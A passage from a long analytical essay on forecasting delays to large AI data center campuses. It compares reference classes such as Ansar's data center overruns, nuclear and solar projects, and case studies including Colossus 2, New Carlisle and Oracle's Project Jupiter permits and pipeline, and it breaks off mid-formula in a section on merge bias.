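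The closest thing to a cross-check is *The Data Center Delivery Problem*, from another vendor, nPlan. It reports that 60% of data center projects slip by more than three months, which is compatible with Ansar's finding that seven in ten are late at all. But nPlan also writes that a $1 billion facility "routinely" costs $1.3 billion, a 30% overrun, while Ansar found 6%. Part of the gap may reflect the worsening that Ansar described after 2022. It is hard to say more, because nPlan bases its analysis on 750,000 past projects of all kinds and doesn't say how many were data centers.

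Sightline's 26% for 2025 is much lower, largely because of its looser year-end test. Ansar compares detailed schedules with a fixed baseline, so it counts a slip from March to June that a year-end test would miss. Semafor reports that another 10% of the 2025 projects quietly changed their target dates, which brings the total to 36%, still only about half of Ansar's older share. Olivia Wang of Sightline also told Latitude Media that companies had probably planned the 2025 projects two or three years earlier, before the current shortages of labor and equipment.

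In 2026 Ansar and colleagues used a broader baseline, the capacity that companies had announced, and wrote that only 35–50% of it was arriving on its original timeline, which would make 50–65% late. Oxford Smith School's press notice reversed this, giving 35–50% as the share behind schedule. Ansar and colleagues advise planners to include scenarios in which 40–60% of announced capacity arrives two to three years late. This is a reasonable stress test for a copper trader, but it shouldn't replace the 34% for a campus that already has a construction schedule, because many of the announcements never had one.

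### What 34% means in months

An average duration of 1.3 years is 15.6 months, and Ansar's slides don't specify whether this is planned or actual time. If it is actual time, the average plan was about 11.6 months and the average delay about four. If it is planned time, the delay was a little over five months and a typical project took almost 21 months in all. (Both calculations treat the average project as if it had the average overrun, so they are approximate.)

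The figure seems more likely to be actual time, because the same slide gives dams an average of 8.2 years, close to the 100 months that dams actually took in Flyvbjerg and Budzier's report. A duration this short also suggests that the measurement starts around the beginning of construction, well after the developer bought the land.

If the delay in the record is applied as a percentage of the schedule, a campus with a 24-month plan would finish eight months late. If it is applied as a number of months, the campus would finish four or five months late. The percentage is the safer default for delays that grow with the amount of work, but both forecasts are much later than one based on the solar record and much earlier than one based on the nuclear record.

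Percentage overruns are misleading when the planned schedule is very short. In March 2025 the developer DataOne, which had no previous data centers in the US, promised to deliver the first 50 megawatts of a New Jersey data center for the cloud company Nebius in four months. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate from satellite images that it took ten or eleven. The schedule overrun was therefore 150–175%, worse than the average for any reactor type, although the building went up faster than the average data center in Ansar's database. A 24-month campus with the same percentage overrun would open at least three years late, but it would be unreasonable to predict that delay because a builder missed a very ambitious deadline by about half a year.

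Knuhtsen and colleagues find that overly optimistic timelines come largely from new developers, who don't allow for late suppliers, bad weather and faulty equipment. This suggests splitting the data center class first by the builder's experience. It would also justify trusting a schedule from Microsoft more than an identical one from a firm building its first site. Nobody has published separate overrun figures for new and experienced builders.

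### Five months faster

SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) has the largest recent set of build times, covering 138 US projects scheduled to open in 2025. The projects totaled 9 gigawatts, or 82% of the capacity added in the US that year. The report measures the time between land clearing, the first structure and completion. Compared with SynMax's older data, the median build was five months shorter and the earliest likely opening was five months earlier.

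SynMax credits faster construction to standardized designs, closer control of supply chains and temporary structures that let some chips start running before the permanent building is ready. It found little remaining difference in build times between regions, but companies were less consistent. Meta had the fastest single project, yet its 11 projects took longer on average than the industry as a whole, so a company's fastest build is a poor basis for forecasting its next one.

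Faster builds aren't necessarily more punctual. Suppose a company used to plan for 20 months and take 25. If both fall by five months, the site is still five months late, and the overrun rises from 25% to 33%. SynMax's review measures how long projects took, so a forecaster can use it to check whether a promised duration is plausible, but not to replace Ansar's percentages. SynMax publishes the improvement but not the median durations, which it sells to clients.

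More surprisingly, SynMax reports that large campuses finished as fast as smaller facilities, and often faster, and advises planners to stop adding time for large sites. But the 138 projects total nine gigawatts, an average of about 65 megawatts each, which is less than half the power of one building at Abilene. Hyperscale campuses also made up 94% of the sample. If that is a share of projects, only about eight smaller facilities were left for comparison. The review is decent evidence that a 200-megawatt site needn't take longer than a 30-megawatt one, but much weaker evidence about gigawatt sites.

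Small sites can be slow. Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's data, includes a Microsoft building in San Antonio where land clearing was almost complete in February 2022. Its first 19 megawatts started only in July 2024, more than 28 months later, because the substation wasn't ready. A 42-megawatt building in Norway took 18 months and met its target of summer 2025. Core Scientific promised to finish rebuilding a 28-megawatt site in Dalton, Georgia, in the first half of 2025 and announced its completion around October. That was about 29% late, measured from the contract signing in June 2024, which is close to Ansar's average. These three sites are anecdotes, but nothing in them suggests that a small building guarantees a short or punctual schedule.

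### The missing tail

We can't tell from SynMax's public review whether data centers have a fat tail of delays, because its medians exclude extreme delays. If seven of the 138 projects were extremely late, removing them would shift the middle of the list by only three or four places, but it would change the apparent chance of an extreme delay from 5% to zero. SynMax keeps the excluded projects for "range analysis" and recommends using ranges, but the review doesn't include how many there were or how late they ran.

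Some of the latest projects couldn't have had a final duration anyway, because they were still unfinished when the review came out in April 2026. An unfinished site that had been due in December 2025 was at least four months late by then, but its final delay could have been six months or thirty.

A boom also makes builds look quicker than they are. If half of all data centers take one year, half take two, and the number of projects started doubles every year, then one-year builds make up two thirds of the openings in 2025. Those builds started in 2024, while the two-year builds started in 2023, when half as many projects began. The same bias affects the older baselines, so it may not explain much of the five-month improvement, but it does mean that the latest data centers to open took less time, on average, than the projects developers have begun will take.

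The review also covers only projects that broke ground. Almost 600 projects were once scheduled to open in 2026, and by April SynMax thought that around 200 would. In a separate post about Britain, where over 40% of projects due by the end of 2027 hadn't started construction, SynMax wrote that US projects at the same stage had "consistently missed" their stated dates. A forecaster can use the 138 projects for a campus already under construction, but not to estimate whether or when construction will start on an empty site.

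### The first gigawatt campuses

Epoch AI's build times come from sites of the right size, but from very few of them. In November 2025 Epoch AI was tracking 13 large US data centers, and none had yet reached a gigawatt of facility power. Every build time in its range of 1 to 3.6 years therefore had a projected end date. The lower end was xAI's plan to build its Colossus 2 campus in Memphis in 12 months.

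Epoch named five campuses that would probably pass a gigawatt in 2026, and its later estimates provide a check on that forecast. The table below multiplies IT power by 1.3, Epoch's typical ratio of facility power to IT power. The later estimates come from Epoch AI's June 2026 table of computing capacity, its page on New Carlisle, its overall data center listing and *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Where Epoch gives only computing capacity for a date, the table scales power in proportion to it.

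| Campus | Month projected in November 2025 | Approximate facility power later | Gigawatt reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic–Amazon New Carlisle | January 2026 | 810 MW in early February, 1,180 MW in late March | Yes, up to two months late |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 630 MW in early June, 1,230 MW by November | Yes, at least three months late |
| Microsoft Fayetteville | March 2026, borderline | Below 880 MW in late 2026 | Probably not |
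| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | 880 MW in late 2026 | Probably not |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | 540 MW in late May, 1,070 MW by November | Yes, probably about three months late |

None of the five seems to have been early. This is a little discouraging, because the projections looked only two to eight months ahead and Epoch could already see the buildings. But Epoch's revisions to its capacity estimates may explain some of the shortfall. Fayetteville, which Epoch now lists as Fairwater Atlanta, was a borderline case from the start and may never have been a full gigawatt. The 1.3 ratio also varies from site to site. New Carlisle has no external cooling equipment, so its ratio is probably lower, although any ratio of 1.1 or more gives the same result for March.

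Epoch's forecast was more accurate for the first phase of Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin. It forecast first operation for March 2026, and its June table dates the capacity to April 16. One site can't establish a pattern, but fewer things can delay a first building than a full gigawatt of capacity.

The table also yields two observed build times. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) reports that construction at New Carlisle began in September 2024, so the campus needed about 18 months to reach a gigawatt. Colossus 2 took 15 to 20 months instead of the planned 12, an overrun of roughly 30% to 70%. Amazon's cloud division called New Carlisle "fully operational" in October 2025, when it had about 400 megawatts of IT power by the same scaling. A year later it had 1,037 megawatts, and Epoch expects 1,925 in early 2028.

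Eighteen months is close to the 15.6-month average in Ansar's database, whose typical data center must have been far smaller, so a gigawatt campus doesn't have to take much longer than an ordinary site. But the first campuses to reach a gigawatt are bound to include the fastest, just as openings in a boom favor quick builds. Meta's Hyperion has been in Epoch's table since December 2024, and Epoch doesn't expect it to open until January 2028. The sample is also selective because Epoch includes a planned site only after construction has started, and only if the site has a significant chance of completion.

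Even a project's start date can be unclear. GlobeSt reports that Prometheus began in 2017 as a conventional data center and that Meta turned it toward AI in early 2025. Depending on which date is used, it is either one of the slowest builds in the industry or one of the quickest.

### From one building to a whole campus

Most projects in the older record are one or two buildings on a site with a grid connection. When a developer puts up seven buildings at once, the campus is complete only when the last one is finished, which will usually be later than a typical building.

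Suppose the seven buildings start together and their delays are independent. The last to open then has a median delay that only about 9% of single buildings would exceed, because 0.5^(1/7) is about 0.91. The first to open has a median delay that about 91% would exceed. If every delay comes from something the buildings share, such as a substation, all seven open together with the same median delay as a single building. A real campus falls between these cases. Ansar's average is therefore likely to be too pessimistic for first operation and too optimistic for the completion of the last hall, at least where the developer starts all the buildings at once.

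This also helps reconcile SynMax's finding with common sense. Large sites can take no longer per building than small ones and still take longer to reach full power. They also need more electricians in one place at once.

The second change is the power supply, for which the older record is less reliable. Ansar told Fierce Network in 2025 that the key risk was poor estimation rather than power or supply chains, because developers know how long those take and can plan for them. A year later, Ansar and colleagues called grid connection perhaps the most acute bottleneck and described finished data halls sitting idle for lack of transformers. Both statements could be true, each for its own year. Developers of sites that opened by 2022 had often secured grid connections before AI demand took off, so the 34% may include little of the waiting that a gigawatt campus now faces.

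Campuses that generate their own electricity are even less like the projects in the old record. Occam Edge's *Confronting the Datacenter Delay Dilemma* examines 18 power projects that operate separately from the grid, including some at data centers, gas terminals and mines. The firm, which sells risk tracking for such projects, scored each one for standardization. The top third averaged about two months of delay and the bottom third about ten. This fits the argument for modular builds, but each third contains only six projects, so the reported on-time rates of 67% and 33% represent four projects and two. The score also includes permit readiness, so it is less surprising that high scorers started sooner and finished closer to their dates.

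A well-funded campus can also miss its date by far more than the published averages. The developers of Oracle's New Mexico campus planned to start construction in late 2025 and begin operating a year later, so opening in 2029 would make it at least two years late on a one-year schedule. Knuhtsen and colleagues attribute the delay to permits and a missing gas pipeline, so building the halls faster would not have helped.

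## Finding the part of the campus that sets the date

A late task delays a campus's opening if it lies on the critical path, the chain of tasks in which any delay moves the finishing date. A missing pipeline can keep a whole campus from opening after its halls are finished, while a hall that runs two months late may not change the opening date. A forecaster who finds the critical path can look for past projects that resemble it, which is easier than finding a reference class that fits every part of the campus.

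Take an invented campus where three chains of work have to finish before three months of commissioning can begin.

| Chain | Tasks | Months needed | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power supply | Permits (9 months), then a substation and line (12) | 21 | None |
| Electrical equipment | Delivery of switchgear for the halls (16), then installation (3) | 19 | 2 months |
| Building | Earthworks and shell (9), then cooling (5) | 14 | 7 months |

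The power supply takes longest, so the campus opens after 21 + 3 = 24 months. A four-month delay to the shell would not change that, because the building chain has seven months of slack, but the same delay to the substation would push the opening to month 28.

If the owner rents generators and has power after 12 months, the power chain gets nine months shorter, but the campus opens only two months sooner because it still has to wait for the switchgear. Press coverage of fast builds tends to miss that shortening one chain helps only until another becomes the longest.

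An outsider can do a rough version of this exercise with public documents. They can list everything that first operation requires, find the latest dated evidence on each item (a permit docket, a pipeline filing, a satellite image of the roof), and add the time each item still needs. They can then check whether the owner has a way around the slowest item. It helps to do this separately for the first hall and the whole campus, because temporary power that can run one hall may not be enough for seven.

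The equipment chain is the hardest to see from outside, because owners seldom publish their orders. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that most critical electrical equipment takes more than a year to arrive, and that suppliers quote three to five years for one small transformer part, the tap-changer bushing. They also report waits of seven to ten years for a grid connection in several metropolitan areas. For on-site generation, Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* gives waits of up to seven years for combined-cycle gas turbines, the type that most large gas plants use.

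The longest of these waits are too long for a two-year build, so any campus that opens in two years must have joined the queues early or found a way around them. Big developers do both. They order transformers before they finish planning a site, and they commonly pay 10–15% up front to hold a place in line for on-site power systems. Two campuses that break ground on the same day can therefore have very different prospects, and a satellite image of bare earth won't show the difference.

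### Fast builds

For Colossus 1, xAI took over a former appliance factory in Memphis. According to *AI datacenters*, the factory stands beside a 1.1-gigawatt gas power plant, and the site had approval for 150 megawatts. So xAI skipped most of the building chain and much of the power chain. It mainly had to obtain and install equipment, which a rich company can speed up. Knuhtsen and colleagues think xAI probably also uses transformers or circuit breakers from the Chinese manufacturer Sieyuan, which may have shortened the wait for equipment.

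xAI built Colossus 1 in less than the two years it had heard the job would take, but it had not promised a completion date, so the project has no schedule overrun to put in a reference class. Colossus 1 is good evidence that installing a cluster can take four months when a building and a power supply already exist, but it is little help in forecasting the schedule of a campus built on farmland.

Colossus 2 is more informative because xAI did have a plan, which was to build it in 12 months. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reported that the company bought a million-square-foot warehouse in Memphis in March 2025 and had 200 megawatts running six months later. Epoch AI is slightly more cautious, reporting that the site had no computing capacity on September 8 and a substantial amount by October 19. To get power quickly, xAI installed gas turbines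 just across the state border in Mississippi. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* suggests the company may have chosen that location because it expected faster approval there.

Bisnow reported that xAI had also secured power for more than a gigawatt by then, and thought the site could reach a gigawatt about three months later. It took much longer. Epoch AI put the site's IT power at 946 megawatts on August 12, 2026, which is about 1.2 gigawatts of facility power at Epoch's usual ratio. That narrows the time taken to reach a gigawatt to about 15 to 17 months, an overrun of roughly 25% to 45%.

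The industry's most celebrated fast builder overran its schedule by about as much as the average data center in Ansar's database, which was 34% late. The build was still very quick, but solving the power problem early didn't make the schedule reliable, and the delay looks more like an ordinary data center's than a solar farm's.

Amazon's New Carlisle campus for Anthropic drew its power from the grid. Amazon also left out external cooling equipment, as it does at many of its sites, which removed a job that usually comes after the roof is on. DataCenterNews reports that seven of the 30 planned buildings were running within seven months of the start of construction in September 2024. Epoch's estimates put the site's capacity at zero on May 10, 2025, and first show capacity on June 23, so the actual time may be closer to nine months.

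Cleanview correctly concludes that grid power delivered the first gigawatt data center, not the jet-engine turbines OpenAI's partners bought. New Carlisle could open quickly only because the grid could supply hundreds of megawatts there by mid-2025. Following its example now is risky, because a developer who requests a connection today may wait several years. A forecaster should ask when the utility agreed to supply the site rather than whether the site uses the grid.

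New Carlisle is also a good example of a modular build in progress. In one set of images in Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer*, buildings 17 and 18 had full roofs while crews were still installing generators and other equipment around them. The land for buildings 19 to 32 was bare, yet the campus already had an estimated 910 megawatts of IT power. But Amazon's original target date doesn't seem to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether New Carlisle was early, on time or late.

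To shorten the building chain, Meta began in the spring of 2025 to put chips in climate-controlled fabric structures with prefabricated power and cooling modules, which the industry calls tents. The chips could start running while the concrete of the permanent buildings was still curing. SynMax dates land clearing at the fastest of these projects to April 27, 2025, and the first structures to June 22, eight weeks later.

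SynMax doesn't give the day when the chips came online, and Meta's original schedule isn't public. SynMax also excludes the tents from its medians because they serve a special purpose and carry more operational risk. Their contribution to capacity is uncertain too. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that Epoch removed the first tent building at Meta's Prometheus campus from its estimate in April 2026. A tent is about as modular as a building can get, so the solar record may be a good reference class for it. But a tent needs as much electricity as a concrete hall, so it helps only an owner who already has power.

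### Slips of a few months

DataOne's New Jersey campus for Nebius shows that a project can run late even after its shell goes up quickly. The plan relied on precast concrete and extensive prefabrication to deliver the first 50 megawatts in four months, but they took ten or eleven. Knuhtsen and colleagues list the dates that DataOne's chief executive posted in March 2025, which were slightly less ambitious than the four-month plan.

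| Target set in March 2025 | Promised | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First 25 MW | July 2025 | About October 2025 |
| First 50 MW | September 2025 | January or February 2026 |
| First 100 MW | End of 2025 | About 25 MW running in mid-December |

The 50-megawatt phase was four or five months late against the September date, an overrun of 67–83%. Against the four-month plan, the overrun for the same building is 150–175%, even though both promises were made in the same month.

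Late deliveries from a few suppliers extended the schedule from four months to six, according to a post by an executive on the project. The shell went up quickly, but the mechanical and electrical work inside took far longer. In September the executive still said full delivery was imminent, while satellite images showed enough rooftop chillers for only 25 megawatts. Crews were still installing the second batch on December 15.

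Prefabrication worked as intended, but the critical path shifted to work inside the building. In absolute terms, the delay is about four or five months, which is what one would expect for an ordinary data center based on Ansar's averages.

Nebius may now face a longer delay over an air permit. Its partner has secured 400 megawatts of ship engines from a manufacturer in Norway to power the campus, but needs the permit to run them. As of mid-2026, opponents or regulators had repeatedly blocked its efforts to get one, Cleanview reports. If the engines need a permit for a major source of pollution, getting it could take years. Adding the first phase's five-month delay to the next phase's schedule would therefore use the wrong reference class, since the next phase may be held up by a regulator rather than by chillers.

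Core Scientific's campus in Denton, Texas, slipped for a wider mix of reasons. In its third-quarter 2024 results, the company said it planned to begin delivering space to CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, by the end of June 2025. The plan covered several sites, including Denton. A quarter later, it told investors about permitting problems, which it said it had resolved, and forecast 250 megawatts across its CoreWeave sites by the end of 2025. It also had to redesign infrastructure because of changes to Nvidia's GB200 system. By mid-2025 it also blamed weather and construction, and Knuhtsen and colleagues suspect that an exploding transformer added to the delay.

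Satellite images from October 29, 2025 showed several Denton buildings with no chillers, so the year-end target was already out of reach. Epoch estimates that Denton had computing power equivalent to about 8,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of May 2025, 40,000 at the end of December and 130,000 in late February 2026, and projects 250,000 for the end of June.

By these numbers, Core Scientific arguably kept its promise to "begin" delivery by June 2025, because a small part of the Denton campus was running in May. But at the end of the year, the campus had only 16% of the capacity that Epoch expected it to have six months later. The site was either on time or roughly half a year late, depending on which promise an analyst uses.

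The redesign at Denton resembles a large IT project because the requirements changed during the work. Denton's other problems look ordinary for a data center. An experienced operator might have allowed for the weather and late suppliers, but hardly for a chip redesign, which the operator doesn't control.

Most of the delay in both cases came after the shell was finished, so an outsider who has to choose one thing to watch in the last six months should count chillers rather than roofs. Chillers are fairly easy to see in satellite images, though roofs are easier.

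### Project Jupiter's air permits

Project Jupiter is Oracle's campus for OpenAI in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. It was due in late 2026, but SemiAnalysis now expects it in 2029. Cleanview's *Stargate Project Jupiter* describes the campus as fully off-grid, with no public plan to connect later, so it can't run until it has its own power plant and fuel for the plant.

The developers first planned two separate gas-turbine power plants, called the East and West microgrids, and applied for air permits on November 17, 2025. A plant that can emit 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year counts as a major source and faces a much heavier review, so the developers asked for caps of 248.90 tons for East and 249.97 for West. The state's Environment Department replied that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. Even the requested caps totaled nearly 499 tons, about twice the threshold for a single plant.

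The choice of turbines was not final. The West application listed 34, from two manufacturers, "depending on availability for purchase". In March 2026 the state moved its decision from April 22 to July 21 and ordered a public hearing, after receiving about 7,155 comments and learning that the developers were about to amend their plans.

On April 27, Oracle and its partners dropped the turbines in favor of up to 2.45 gigawatts of fuel cells from Bloom Energy, which turn gas into electricity without burning it. Expected emissions of nitrogen oxides fell to about 37 tons a year. But the developers had to withdraw their applications and file a new one, which restarted permitting more than five months after the first filing.

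The new application has also been interrupted. D'Ammassa (2026), in *Project Jupiter air permit hearing set for October in Sunland Park*, gave a hearing date of October 19, but the state then moved it up to September 14. In August the state Supreme Court paused the case. It refused a partial restart (Bowling (2026), *New Mexico's top court denies Project Jupiter request*), then rejected two challenges to the project in mid-September and let permitting resume.

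Emails between the state and the developers, made public in October, showed that independent modeling had found more pollution than the developers predicted, according to Heatmap News' *A Giant Data Center Offers a Permitting Reform Test Case* (2026). Oracle then said it would try to cut the site's emissions by more than 30%. A decision expected in November now looked likely to be delayed.

Megaprojects get into trouble this way. The early decision to split the power plant in two to stay under a threshold led to a redesign, which restarted the permit and left more time for lawsuits. The fuel cells also add a technical risk. Although Bloom makes them in a factory, as a modular build would require, its installations before the AI boom were usually only a few megawatts. As with the AP1000's factory-made sections, the builder is using prefabricated units in a way that nobody has tried at this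 scale.

### The 17-mile pipeline

Fuel cells still need gas, about 400,000 dekatherms (400 billion British thermal units) a day when the campus runs at full power. Transwestern plans to deliver it through the 17-mile Green Chile pipeline, which would cost $60 million. That is less than 0.04% of the up to $165 billion that developers have talked of investing in Project Jupiter, so a forecaster who weighted each part of the campus by its cost would give the pipeline almost no weight.

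In September 2025 Transwestern signed an agreement that set first service for August 15, 2026. On January 29 it applied under a fast procedure to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which approves interstate pipelines. On March 20 the State Land Office refused to let the pipeline cross state trust land. In April the commission's staff protested that the application lacked a sign-off from the state's historic preservation office. The applicants missed the deadline for fixing this, and on May 15 the commission opened a full review, which includes an analysis of other routes.

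Other approvals came easily. Kiowa County Press' *BLM fast-tracks ‘Green Chile’ pipeline construction review* reports that the federal Bureau of Land Management gave expedited permission for a 16-mile stretch on public land. But the pipeline could not carry gas with a section missing, so a single refusal mattered more than all the approvals the developers had won.

The state land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, refused the route again on July 15, citing water use, emissions and the lack of benefit for state lands. *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (Stan, 2026) reports that a month later Transwestern moved the pipeline's opening to February 1, 2027. In October New Mexico's attorney general called the federal review of the pipeline "inadequate" (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission’s review*).

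The gas should have arrived on August 15, but its absence probably wasn't delaying the campus yet. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* found no completed roofs in images from late June. Adding Epoch's usual 150 days from roof to first operation gives late November at the earliest, so the pipeline had at least three months of slack. That slack is now gone, as *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (Gentin, 2026) reported on November 5 that the campus had constructed buildings without power.

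To get around the pipeline, Oracle is considering bringing gas by truck, which it has done for more than a year at a data center in Salt Lake City (Gentin, 2026, *Oracle to consider delivering natural gas by truck to Project Jupiter*). If a tanker of liquefied gas carries about 900 dekatherms, the full campus would need around 440 trucks a day, or about one every three minutes. A first phase of 200 megawatts would need about 36 a day, which is expensive but plausible. Trucks could therefore let the campus start operating much earlier, but could hardly speed up its completion.

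But they can't replace the air permit. The developers had not started building the fuel-cell plant by mid-October because they were waiting for the state's decision (Gentin (2026), in *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues*). This suggests that the critical path to first operation is now the permit, followed by construction of the power plant, and that the better-known pipeline is a secondary constraint.

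### When will Project Jupiter open?

Published dates for Project Jupiter run from early 2027 to 2029, partly because they refer to different events.

| Forecaster | Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, June 2026 | First half of 2027 | Delivery to the customer | Company guidance |
| Cleanview | Mid-2027 at the earliest | First buildings online | Construction pace up to April 2026, compared with Abilene |
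| Epoch AI, July 2026 | End of 2028 | Completion of the whole site | A stormwater permit's end date, plus a year |
| SemiAnalysis, June 2026 | 2029 | First power | The federal pipeline review |

Oracle and Epoch could both be right, since a first building could open in the spring of 2027 and the last one at the end of 2028. SemiAnalysis contradicts both, because it expects the first power only after Epoch's completion date.

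Epoch AI's date comes from the building chain. Epoch started from the stormwater permit's construction end date of December 31, 2027, and added a year to be conservative, given the state of the site. That is a sensible way to forecast when the halls will be finished, but the permit contains no information about gas or air quality. I would treat the end of 2028 as an early date for the complete campus rather than the most likely one.

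The supply of fuel cells supports the same conclusion. In the spring of 2026, Bloom could make about one gigawatt of fuel cells a year and planned to reach two gigawatts a year by the end of the year. At the higher rate, making 2.45 gigawatts would take almost 15 months even if Bloom sold to nobody else. At the lower rate, it would take nearly two and a half years.

SemiAnalysis had good reasons for its 2029 forecast in June. The pipeline had just lost its fast procedure, and Transwestern had told regulators under oath that no workable alternative route existed. Since then, the federal commission has produced an environmental assessment, the court has let the permit case resume, and Oracle has begun to consider trucks. These are reasons to expect first power before 2029, though none of them overturns the land commissioner's refusal.

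Oracle's guidance now looks very tight. Oracle can meet it only if the state grants the permit soon and crews build and test at least part of a new kind of power plant by the end of June. Oracle's public statements don't help much in judging the odds, because the company had reason to stress the risk of delay to regulators and play it down to investors. In May it told the federal commission that "time is of the essence" and that delay would endanger the project's broader objectives. In July, days after the second refusal, it said that the project remained on schedule (Oladimeji, 2026, *New Mexico Rejects Gas Pipeline for Oracle's 2.5GW Project Jupiter Data Center*).

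In November the developers joined the state in asking to postpone the permit hearing. Gentin notes that this was the first time they had wanted a later date for the permit. The request is probably the most informative news of the autumn, since developers with idle buildings have good reason to avoid delay.

Even if Oracle delivers at the end of June 2027, the campus will be about six months behind its original target of late 2026, a 50% overrun on a one-year plan. If SemiAnalysis is right, the overrun will be at least 200%, which is worse than the mean for any type of reactor. But the cause would be closer to the years that solar farms spend waiting for permission to connect to the grid than to reactor-like engineering.

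### Transmission approval in Port Washington

OpenAI and Oracle's campus in Port Washington, Wisconsin, raises the same issue for the grid. A campus of this size usually needs new high-voltage lines and substations, and Wisconsin's Public Service Commission has to approve major new lines before construction starts. Epoch estimated that the site had no capacity in mid-February 2026, but work there had only recently begun, so this isn't evidence of delay.

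A promised completion date for the lines combines a forecast of regulatory approval with a forecast of construction, and the two have very different records. Transmission lines have a good record, but it mainly covers construction and includes almost nothing about how long a commission takes to approve a line or how often it asks for another route.

For Port Washington, a forecaster should start with the commission's docket. If the approval is final and nobody is challenging it in court, the good record of transmission lines applies. Otherwise, the lines' completion date depends on a decision that engineers don't control. The forecaster would then do better to look up how long the same commission took to decide on its last several large lines than to use a percentage from another industry.

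### Choosing a class for each part

These eight campuses are well known because they were unusually fast, late or large, so the share of them that ran into permit trouble isn't a reliable estimate of how often campuses do in general.

Selective press coverage can make long delays look much more common than they are. Suppose that 200 campuses open. Ten set speed records, 20 are more than a year late, and the other 170 are unremarkable. Journalists write about 8 of the record-setters, 16 of the very late campuses and 17 of the rest. In a sample drawn from those articles, 16 of 41 campuses, or 39%, were more than a year late, compared with 10% of all the campuses that opened.

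Well-documented cases still help show how delays happen. In the table, the types of delay come from these cases, and any numbers come from the classes of past projects.

| Part of the campus | Class to start from | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Air permits and rights-of-way | Megaprojects, for the risk of very long delays; recent decisions by the same agency, for the length | Project Jupiter's permit and pipeline each depend on a few officials and courts |
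| Grid connection and approval of new lines | Recent large customers of the same utility and regulator | Solar farms' waits of several years are a warning, but a campus goes through a different process |
| Building an approved line | Transmission lines, typically about a month late if late | The work is repetitive once the route is settled |
| On-site generators of a familiar kind | Fossil-fuel power plants, 36% late on average | Colossus 2's turbines came quickly, but most gas plants in Flyvbjerg's data were late |
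| On-site generators at a new scale | Megaprojects | Project Jupiter's fuel cells have no close precedent |
| Transformers and switchgear | The same supplier's recent deliveries of the same model | Late suppliers added two months in New Jersey |
| Shell | Modular builds, with wind farms' 22% as a cautious figure | Meta's tents and DataOne's precast shell went up in weeks or months |
| Cooling and electrical work | Data centers already built, 34% late on average | This work held back both New Jersey and Denton |
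| Racks, network and commissioning | Large IT systems, for the last few months only | Faults may appear only when everything runs together |

The 34% figure comes from whole data centers, so applying it to cooling and electrical work alone is a guess. It may be too low if that work causes most of the delay in ordinary data centers. The choice of class should also change as the project advances. The first row no longer applies once a campus has its final air permit, and if a campus switches to a new chip halfway through, the forecast for its cooling work should move toward the IT class.

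A forecaster also can't simply add up the delays from the rows, because some of the work may happen in parallel. If a permit runs eight months late and the cooling five, the campus opens eight months late when the two chains run side by side with no slack, and thirteen months late when crews can't start the cooling until the permit arrives.

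## Turning the classes into a probability distribution for a delivery date

Suppose a company starts constructing one building on an AI campus and promises to open it in 20 months. A forecaster who applies each candidate class to the whole building gets very different dates.

| Class | Calculation | Opening month |
|---|---|---|
| Solar farms, average delay of the late ones | 20 + 1 | 21 |
| Data centers already built, mean overrun | 20 × 1.34 | 26.8 |
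| Pressurized water reactors, median overrun | 20 × 1.40 | 28 |
| Pressurized water reactors, mean overrun | 20 × 1.61 | 32.2 |
| Nuclear plants, mean delay in months | 20 + 35 | 55 |

Each row gives a single date, but overruns vary within each class. About one in five nuclear projects took more than twice as long as planned, so the nuclear class implies about a 20% chance that this building will open after month 40.

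### Percentages or months?

The last two rows describe very similar projects, yet they differ by almost 23 months. That is twice the gap between the solar farms and the mean reactor, so the choice of units matters more here than the choice between the best and worst classes.

The nuclear plants with the 35-month average delay had planned schedules of roughly 55 months, so adding all 35 months to a 20-month plan assumes that a short project is delayed by as many months as a long one.

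Forecasters usually express delays as percentages of planned duration, mostly by convention. Vazquez (2023) notes in *Emerge of scaling in project schedules* that reference class forecasts have always done this, and knows of no argument that justifies it. Vazquez used schedules from 118 construction projects to model how late each would run, then looked for the scaling that left the fewest outliers. With no scaling, 45% of the projects lay above the most common value. Dividing delays by planned duration cut this to 30%, and dividing them by a quantity based on the number of tasks and the longest task cut it to 16%.

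This mildly supports percentages over months, but it isn't a strong reason to adopt the more complicated scaling, because the delays came from a model rather than finished projects. The model also gives one project a 95% chance of finishing more than 42 years late, which is hard to believe.

ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, decided to add 180 days to the start date of every large new electricity user in its forecast, however long the user's construction schedule. *Long-Term Load Forecast Update (2025-2031) and Methodology Changes* (Vegas, Rickerson and Scheel, 2025) reported that such users due to start between 2022 and 2024 had started about 220 days late on average. With a 220-day delay, the example building would open in month 27.2, close to the 26.8 from the data center class. If the average leaves out users that were still waiting to connect, the true average delay was longer.

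Whether delays are measured in percentages or months matters much less when the class has planned schedules about as long as the new project's. Geothermal plants had planned schedules of roughly 19 months. Applying their 59% overrun to the new building's 20-month schedule gives an opening in month 31.8, and adding their 11-month delay gives month 31.

The building and its permits or grid connection need separate distributions. A permit or grid connection can run 35 months late even if the hall takes only 20 months to build, because the agency or utility doesn't work to the hall's schedule. But month 55 is not a credible forecast for a building with a secure power supply.

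### The later of two delays

The building can't open until both the hall and its power supply are ready, so the later of the two sets the date. Schedulers call the extra risk at such a point merge bias. The US Government Accountability Office's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* describes a Coast Guard shipbuilding schedule in which 57 tasks led directly into the delivery milestone. If each task had an independent 99% chance of being on time, the chance that all 57 would be on time would be 56%.

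The inputs for the 20-month building are illustrative. Let the building's own delay, B, be exponential with a mean of 5 months. An exponential distribution has a thin tail, and 5 months is 25% of the plan, which falls between the mean overruns for wind farms and data centers. The chance that the building work runs more than d months late is

P(B > d) = e^(−d/5)

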